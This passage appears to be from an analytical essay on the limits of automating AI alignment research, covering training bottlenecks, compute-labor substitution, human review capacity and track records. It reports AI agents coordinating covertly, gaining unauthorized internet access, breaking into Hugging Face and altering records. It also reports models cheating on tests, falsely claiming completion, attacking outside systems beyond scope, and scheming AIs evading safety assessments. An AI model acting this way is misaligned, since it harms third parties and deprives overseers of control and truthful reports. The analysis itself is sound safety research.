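| 5% | 15 months | 5.7 months | 21 months |
| 10% | 30 months | 5.4 months | 35 months |
| 20% | 60 months | 4.8 months | 65 months |

With 5% waiting, making the AIs another ten times faster would save about five months. Halving the waiting would save seven and a half.

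Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Five such runs in a row would mean at least fifteen months of waiting. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant slow process in AI research, but they found no direct evidence of how much such processes could hold back progress.

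### Why more chips don't shorten training in proportion

A model learns through a long series of small updates to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. For each update, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates which changes would reduce its errors. Each update starts from the parameters the last one produced, so it can't begin until that one is finished. Within each update, the examples also have to pass through the model's layers in order.

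More chips help by making larger batches possible. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the parameters, so training needs fewer updates. But once the estimate is good, more examples add little. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes a trade-off that works out to

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + C/B)

examples needed = minimum examples × (1 + B/C)

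B is the batch size, and C is the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches reduce the number of updates much less. When B equals C, training needs twice the minimum number of updates. With ten times as many chips and a batch ten times as large, it needs 1.1 times the minimum, so the run takes 45% less time but uses 5.5 times as many examples. Even with unlimited chips, the run would take at least half the original time.

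Below the critical size, more chips can save a lot of time. *Power Lines* (2025) cites the example of BERT, an early language model. A new training method allowed batches 64 times larger, which helped cut BERT's training from three days to 76 minutes. Doubling the batch size from about 8 million to 17 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) brought no further speedup.

Better methods can also reduce the number of updates. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. They began training a small model with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the critical size rose. The model needed 43% fewer updates and ended up slightly better than the original.

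Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, also involves waiting. In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), seven of eight attempts at a task finished within 148 seconds, but the eighth took 470, and the model couldn't learn from any of them until all eight had finished. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes training on tasks that last for hours. If every update had to wait for a three-hour attempt, 500 updates would take about two months. Better scheduling reduces the time chips spend idle, and *Part II* (2025) reports cutting one reinforcement learning run from 10.2 hours to 8.3, but scheduling doesn't shorten a three-hour task. The wait could become a problem for alignment if, as Chen and colleagues warn, some failures appear only when a model works on its own for days.

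Companies also have some choice over how long they train. Epoch AI estimates that leading training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company that starts later can overtake them with better chips and algorithms. Faster progress therefore shortens the best run length. Epoch AI's central estimates give 8.6 months, but if algorithms improved 20 times faster, the same reasoning would give about 16 days. Automated research might lead companies to train in many short runs, each a smaller step than today's.

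Alignment researchers can often avoid a full training run by changing only its last stages, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in its work on Opus 4.8. Chan and colleagues list repeatedly improving the same model as one possible way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

### Which alignment questions have to wait

Researchers can already answer some alignment questions on small models, such as whether a particular set of training examples makes a model less likely to give in to a user's mistaken belief. Anthropic's agents tested ideas of this kind in August. Their training runs were short but still took roughly a third of each round's time, so agents that thought infinitely fast could have completed the same rounds only about three times as fast.

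Other questions depend on a capability that no model has yet. One is whether a model that understands its work better than any human does will report its mistakes honestly. Researchers can imitate this situation with small models, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but the imitation may leave out whatever makes the real case hard. Redwood Research expects that, from a point not far above the level needed for handoff, more capable models will be harder to align, partly because people will find their work harder to oversee. If so, results from today's models will be too optimistic, and researchers won't learn by how much until someone trains a more capable one. They can write the tests in advance, which saves time once the model exists but doesn't speed up its development.

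A few questions need long observation in real use. Suppose a company wants to know whether employees who supervise an AI agent still check its work carefully after six months without a visible mistake. Finding out takes six months. The company could simulate the employees with faster AIs, but it would then learn how the AIs behave rather than how people do.

Running more copies of an agent reveals rare failures sooner. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 working days, a company running 10,000 copies will see about one case a day. But more copies don't speed up a failure that takes months to develop in each workplace.

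### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Experiments also need chips, and a company with a huge number of AI researchers may not have enough chips to test their ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of released models, and the rest went to experiments.

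Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, extra labor speeds up research only to a certain point unless computing power grows too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard formula to AI research. If computing power stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight, the speed of progress relative to today is

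speed = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is the amount of labor relative to today. The table below shows the ceilings the formula implies, along with the result for a thousandfold increase in labor.

| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 5× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |

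According to Forethought, estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for US manufacturing is 0.7. Forethought thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. The other estimates come from small changes in the number of workers and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. AI researchers could also design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips.

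In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how each company's ratio of research computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If companies shift strongly toward whichever input becomes cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

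They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, and σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments. The two estimates differ because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to a researcher, but an experiment on a model of the latest size became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they needed those experiments.

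The data are too weak to decide between these answers. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so we can learn very little from the data about how companies trade them off against staff. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that it used nine times as much computing power for research as for training, though that estimate may count experiments more broadly. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

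*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* instead sets σ at 1 but gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight. A thousand times the labor would then make progress ten times as fast, compared with 32 times in Forethought's formula.

Much of the disagreement is over how large experiments need to be. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers can run far fewer near-full-size experiments than they could ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help most at large scale, which small experiments could easily miss. Alignment researchers have the same problem when a fix that works on a small model does little for a commercial one, as happened with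 the method Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and computing power and comparing their progress. AI labor would make this experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

Some direct evidence already suggests that better judgment can replace experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had models and human experts choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip and could run only one experiment at a time. The eight tasks included making a model resist adversarial prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing time on average (plausible range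 1.15 to 4.37). Because the experiments ran one after another, this reduced serial time, which extra chips can't always do. If better choices cut the 15 months of waiting in the 25-year example by the same factor, the whole chunk would take about a year instead of 21 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, so it is uncertain whether such savings carry over to slower research. Models are also improving faster at reaching an expert's result cheaply than at going beyond it. The measure of the first ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and the measure of the second about every 15 months.

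### Does safety research need less computing power?

Redwood Research expects safety work to gain more from thinking, relative to computing power, than capabilities work does. If so, the safety tax should shrink as AI labor becomes abundant and chips remain scarce.

Anthropic's August experiment gives this some support. Five agents working for 48 hours would use about $960 of model time per failure. Their training runs took about 80 hours of chip time, or $240 at an assumed $3 an hour. The agents' thinking therefore made up about four-fifths of the combined cost. For AI development in general, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models.

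The comparison is crude, and the August agents were cheap partly because they worked on small models and on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Much of current alignment research is empirical. Researchers train a model, test it and adjust the training, which costs far more with the largest models. Redwood Research's claim best fits conceptual work, where current AIs are least reliable.

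Research that needs little computing power can still be slow. For example, a six-month study of employees supervising an agent needs hardly any computing power beyond what it takes to run the agent.

### Learning from real use

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AIs can't become good at most things inside a data center, because only real use shows whether they are succeeding. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, Reed says the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench, a coding test.

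Reed doubts that simulation can replace real use, because part of what an AI needs to learn is how customers and competitors will respond, and nobody knows that until they respond. Developers could instead try to build an AI that learns very quickly once deployed, but Reed argues that they would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

Reed's argument is about capabilities and applies only partly to alignment. Developers need real use to discover what people want in situations nobody anticipated. But they can find out whether an agent will tamper with its own records without putting it on the market, by staging an opportunity and watching. For the most dangerous failures, they have little choice but to rely on staged tests, since the first reliable feedback from real use could be a catastrophe.

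Tests can also produce surprises. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests but coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorized internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. This large test caused real harm before any customer was involved.

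After an incident like this, researchers can stage many variations of it and choose the ones most likely to reveal the cause. AI labor could do much of that in days. But if nobody thought to test for a failure, researchers still have to wait until it first occurs.

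## Human understanding and the checking of results

AIs could produce far more research than people can read. Greenblatt estimates that a company gets 100,000 labor-years of alignment research in two months. If each labor-year produced one paper, and 100 human researchers each read one paper carefully every working day, they would need about four years to read them all. If people have to understand AI-made research before relying on it, their reading speed limits how quickly it can be used, and faster AIs only lengthen the backlog.

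### Does human supervision add or multiply?

An online essay, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, contrasts two simple pictures of how human and AI work combine. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they can direct and judge the AIs' work. With H for the human contribution and A for AI labor:

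additive: progress = H + A

multiplicative: progress = H × A

Suppose A is 1,000 and H is 10. Doubling H raises progress by about 1% in the additive model, but doubles it in the multiplicative one. So if the additive model is right, today's human research hardly matters, because AIs will soon do far more. If the multiplicative model is right, what people learn today will be much more useful later, when they have AIs to direct. People also take years to learn a field, and in the multiplicative model those years are serial work that extra AI labor can't replace.

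One reader of the essay doubted that human supervision would limit research for long. The reader expected companies to be held back instead by being unable to use their most powerful models safely without better oversight methods. In the reader's view, working on those methods would help with every research problem at once. The reply was that nobody can yet measure how safe a particular use of a model is, and that learning to do so would take the kind of fundamental research the reader wanted to put second.

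Another reader's experience fits the multiplicative model. Language models give this reader useful answers only to questions the reader could almost answer alone, because the models usually give several convincing wrong answers before the right one. The reader suggested that some people's competence might be negative, so that more AI help would leave them worse off.

In Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, a little human guidance helped a great deal in April but made no difference in August, so the experiments don't settle how much such guidance matters. A computer scored the results in both, so people had much less to judge than they would in open-ended research.

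### Safety assessments that look sound and are wrong

People may also misjudge the research they do read. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain how these mistakes could lead to disaster even if no AI is scheming.

In one hypothetical scenario, a company uses each generation of AI agents to help align the next. Before it deploys a new agent, human and AI researchers combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor.

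This plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more interested in a case where people don't know, because the assessment looks convincing and nobody has noticed an error in it. The company then deploys a misaligned AI, believing it is safe.

Such errors are likely on hard-to-check tasks where human judgment is also systematically wrong. One of these tasks is judging how much an experiment reveals about a more powerful system. Researchers must make this judgment because they can't safely give a powerful AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models they have trained to misbehave.

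Another such task is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers initially put the probability of scheming at 50%. An honest agent would pass all ten studies, and a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case any agent would pass all ten. The probability of scheming is then about 9% after ten passes, and ninety more studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

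This is also a problem for Sam Bowman's plan to catch misaligned models with half a dozen largely independent tests. The tests may share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

### Why reviewers might miss AI errors

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. One reason is that developers train AIs on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an AI writes 100 flawed papers, and reviewers would catch the error in 80 of them. If training eliminates those 80 errors, reviewers will find nothing wrong with the AI's work, even though the other 20 errors remain. Further training could make this worse by teaching the AI to be more persuasive where reviewers can't check.

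AI errors may also be unlike human ones. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognize a test from signs less obvious than a filename.

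Humans may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. A method for aligning superintelligence might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns in more data than any person could read. Reviewers could then say whether the argument for it seemed plausible, but not whether it was correct.

The agents are also likely to make the same mistakes as one another, a problem mathematicians already face. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find errors in a promising AI-written argument. Their objections often save time, but their agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct, because their errors aren't independent. Idrissi therefore still reads the argument critically afterward. Checking is harder with a large volume of research, which contains more errors and more hidden connections between them, and puts reviewers under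 pressure to read quickly.

The evidence so far comes from errors that people did catch. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These figures suggest that models often hide their failures on tasks too hard for them, but the figures don't measure how many errors went unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues say that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than reviewed human research, but they don't claim to have measured whether it does.

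In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes, though this can be slow. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. An experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley gave strong evidence against it in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity removed the need for it in 1905, 18 years later. Bowkis and colleagues argue, as Soares does, that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe. With agents too weak to take over, a wrong assessment would usually do limited harm and give researchers something to learn from, though the lesson might not apply to stronger agents.

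### Proposed remedies

Companies could improve human review by choosing and training reviewers more carefully, or by requiring agents to point out the most important decisions in their work. Bowkis and colleagues think this probably won't be enough, and they discuss two more ambitious approaches.

The first approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will only learn to predict their results. People also can't directly confirm that the skill has carried over, because they can't reliably judge the harder task.

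The second approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. AIs can break a hard question into easier ones, or two AIs can debate it in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about the next agent. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Debate was designed for chains of deduction, where one false step defeats the argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many pieces of partial evidence.

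Researchers can test both approaches on problems with known answers. They could ask non-experts to judge work that normally only experts can judge, and measure how much an oversight method helps. They could give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers, and another could try to find them with AI help. AIs could prepare these tests quickly, but the human judges would still work at human speed.

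Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce how much people need to read. An agent would regularly produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Its score would depend on how well a second agent, given only those studies, could predict the conclusions of the whole body. People could then keep up by reading the new studies. A high score would show only that these studies match the original conclusions, which could still be false.

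### Which alignment research people can evaluate

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an earlier essay that Bowkis and colleagues cite. He sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | whether a score improved | making a model better at predicting text, or less likely to cheat on tests |
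| Normal science | experiments, predictions and mathematical arguments | biology and physics; finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | thinking and arguing, with no decisive test available in time | philosophy and futurism; overall plans for making AI safe |

The categories depend on how people check an idea rather than how hard it was to find. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

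He places much of current alignment research in normal science, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. Alignment researchers even have some advantages over biologists, because they can examine and alter any part of a model and run many of their experiments at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual research, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy can last indefinitely. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

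Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. He gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer usually has good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good research, but may have less reason to think so about an AI.

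His answer is to start with work that people can evaluate. AIs as good as the best human researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight and other ways of checking research. For example, they could test whether physicists who know little string theory can reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI that hasn't seen those results. They could also insert mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. People could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research.

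Carlsmith suggests that AIs could continue their research while people review it, with the reviewers stepping in only when they find a problem. This would remove most of the waiting from the research, but the company would still have to wait for the reviewers to finish before making any irreversible decision.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science depends on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups the design of benchmarks and other measures with conceptual work, and says it is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. If so, AIs could soon automate the experiments but not the choice of what to measure. Chen and colleagues say their August experiment avoids the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because it used a benchmark to test whether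 each fix worked. That protects against reviewers' mistakes about individual fixes, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety case is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk. He also agrees that the stakes are unusual, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case. They differ mainly on how much conceptual judgment the early steps require. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can develop trustworthy AI researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that even an early assessment depends on judgments that people tend to get wrong.

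### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Checking can be extremely fast when it doesn't depend on human judgment. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He found it by working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

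Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person reading one line of Alpöge's proof per second, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to finish. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one program checked the proof in 28 minutes and another in a little over three minutes. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

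The communities confirmed four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Every step of the proof follows the rules of logic.

Computers can do almost all of the last three. Only the first requires people to understand what the mathematics means, and in this case it was easy. The statement is two lines of code, which in essence mean that every zero of a certain function lies on a particular line, apart from some well-known exceptions. Experts had already checked it carefully as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. So people could be sure the proof was correct before anyone had explained its ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities hope mathematicians will now explain them.

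Even in mathematics, the formal statement of a theorem can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret Lean proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it accidentally allows the numbers to be zero. The post also looks at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Other statements are too long to check at a glance. One formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully.

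A model's parameters are exact numbers, so a computer can in principle prove facts about the model's calculations. But nobody has stated exactly what "this system is aligned" means, because nobody has written down in mathematical terms what developers and users intend, or listed every situation the system will face. Researchers could prove that a system meets a simpler definition, but people would still have to judge whether that definition captures what they care about. That judgment is one of the hard-to-check tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

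A bad definition of alignment could also be harder to notice than the mistake about Fermat's theorem. The faulty version of the theorem is false and can't be proved, so mathematicians who tried would soon discover that something was wrong. If a definition of alignment is too weak, it would be easier to prove that a system meets it than to prove the same for a good definition, and a successful proof would not reveal the problem.

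Formal proof can still save reviewers time on the parts of alignment that are exact. For example, a computer could check that a theorem in alignment theory follows from its assumptions, leaving people to judge only whether the assumptions are realistic.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Theoretical computer scientists now have to deal with AI-written papers that their own authors may not understand. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. Such authors probably couldn't explain their results at a conference or answer questions about them.

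For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five submissions and made all submissions public, with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers must still make their own judgments. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits, so a correct proof could be rejected because no author can explain it.

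The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the new rules. Even with the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching all of them once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The videos let the committee find out whether authors understand their work in less time than it would take to check every proof. The organizers describe the rules as experiments, and it is too early to know how well they work. An AI company could adopt a similar rule of not relying on any alignment result until an employee could explain it, but its research would then move only as fast as those employees could learn.

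Software companies have handled the same pressure differently. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and almost 200,000 proposed changes at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached its goal after ten months, and by then it was labeling about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

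Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many changes. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company accepted less thorough human review, so human reading speed didn't limit output. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, nor did the number of later fixes.

This result is encouraging for ordinary software, where users soon run into many of the mistakes, but less so for alignment, where a serious flaw might stay hidden for much longer. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually well prepared to use AI.

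Automated review doesn't seem to have solved reviewers' difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed. But those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest teams were the most likely to adopt it. Developers disagree about how involved people should be. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that people must not review the agents' code, while other developers think that people should remain accountable for every step.

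### The cost of waiting for people to understand

Waiting for people to check AI research is risky if outside dangers grow in the meantime, for example because a less careful rival is catching up. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and needs conceptual work that would take human researchers 25 years. The company has to do the work 100 times faster to finish before it loses the lead. If people have to follow every step, and AI tools make them ten times faster, the work will take two and a half years.

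Some people conclude that the company should hand the research to AIs early and let them work without waiting for human checks. It would use the least capable AIs that could do the job, because weaker AIs are less able to deceive their testers. It would have to test them thoroughly beforehand, since little could stop them afterward if they were scheming.

Whether to wait depends on how much risk the checking removes and how much builds up in the meantime. If outside dangers carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each month, six months of checking adds about 11 percentage points of risk. The wait is worthwhile only if the checking lowers the chance of a catastrophic mistake by more than 11 points. Nobody knows either number well. The comparison also assumes that the AIs would end the outside danger as soon as they took over the work, and that nothing else would. If the rival might have setbacks,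 or governments might agree to slow down, waiting looks better.

The opposite view is that people should not use research they don't understand, however urgent it seems. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, takes a related position on mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that a computer has verified in Lean, but considers this basically an appeal to authority and doesn't claim to know a result is true before studying it personally. In mathematics, people can accept a result now and study it later. The case for a stricter rule in alignment is that people who rely on a mistaken result may not get the chance to study it later. If the multiplicative model is right, people who stop following the research will also become worse at directing it.

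A strict rule would be hard for one company to keep if its rivals ignored it. People also rely on aircraft and software that no single person fully understands. In those cases, though, somebody usually understands each part, and failures have taught engineers what to check.

The time needed depends heavily on how many of the results people would have to understand. The 100 readers who would need four years for 100,000 papers could read the 1,000 most important ones in ten working days. But somebody has to choose those 1,000, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent does, people are trusting its judgment about which papers matter.

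## Building a track record before trusting automated researchers

People who can't check every result from an automated researcher may still trust it if its earlier work turned out well, as they do with human experts. To build a track record, the AI has to do enough work, and somebody has to find out how good each piece was. AI labor greatly speeds up the work, but finding out how good it was can take anywhere from minutes to years, depending on the type of work.

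### What a clean record shows

Suppose an AI has completed n research tasks without a failure. If it fails a share p of such tasks, its chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about

3/n

If an AI completes 300 independent tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because an AI with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. After 3,000 such tasks, the limit is about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

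A company can collect this kind of evidence in parallel. If each task takes two days, 3,000 copies of a model can finish all 3,000 tasks in two days, given enough chips.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what the AI will do next. If each of the 12,000 alignment AIs in Greenblatt's two-month estimate did one task, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 12 failures. That is tolerable if the failures are wasted experiments, but not if one of them could be a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate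 such reliability in complex software.

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely when copies of one model do all the tasks. If the model misunderstands a statistical test, it will probably misuse that test in every task that calls for it. The formula that gave the number of independent judges in a group of copies also gives a rough count of independent tasks:

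n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between failures on any two tasks. The table shows the limit on the failure rate after a clean record.

| Tasks without a failure | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.31% | 3.0% |

With a correlation of just 0.01, 3,000 tasks count as about 97 independent ones, and adding more tasks can never raise that number above 100. These figures are approximate because the formula describes the precision of averages, and the true limit depends on how failures cluster.

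A clean record also gives no way to estimate the correlation, since it contains no failures to compare. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from three trials, in which 2,424 young children received 10,249 treatments with fluoride varnish, which protects against tooth decay. Staff reached parents after 8,548 of the treatments, and the investigators attributed no health problems to the varnish. The upper limit on the rate of such problems was 0.035% if treatments of the same child were independent and 0.148% if they were perfectly correlated.

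Perfect correlation raised the limit only about fourfold because each child had about four treatments. Copies of an AI model all have the same parameters, so a record of 3,000 tasks may be more like 3,000 treatments of one child. Varying the tasks makes the record more informative. If a company tests 100 kinds of task with 30 near-duplicates of each, the record provides about as much evidence as 100 distinct tasks, however quickly the copies finish them.

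A track record also depends on graders noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If graders notice only half of an AI's failures, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support an upper limit of 0.2% on its failure rate instead of 0.1%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, a fourth case turned up in transcripts the search had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

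### What more trials cannot supply

Some work can't be judged until long after it's done. An AI could write a thousand forecasts about next year in an hour, but nobody could grade them until next year. The same goes for alignment methods meant for models that don't exist yet. Running more copies of the AI would only produce more work that can't be graded yet.

Tests may also leave out conditions the AI will meet later. Littlewood and Strigini point out that test results predict reliability only if the tests resemble real use, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

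Some tasks are too dangerous to include in a test. Redwood Research gives the examples of training a smarter AI and urging governments to change course. A company can watch an AI plan these tasks, but the AI's track record won't include cases where it carried them out and the consequences became clear.

Extra trials are least useful for detecting a scheming AI that behaves well until it matters. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at Greenblatt's 40%. If a scheming AI would pass every test, 3,000 clean tasks leave that probability at 40%. If it would give itself away once in 1,000 tasks on average, it would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, and the probability of scheming would fall to about 3%. A long clean record is therefore good evidence only against a careless schemer. Redwood Research expects that a determined AI could fool most of the tests Redwood proposes, so it assumes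 that developers have already dealt with scheming by other means.

### What models say and what they do

Interviewing a model would build a record quickly, since it can answer thousands of questions about right and wrong in minutes, but its answers may not match its behavior. In a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

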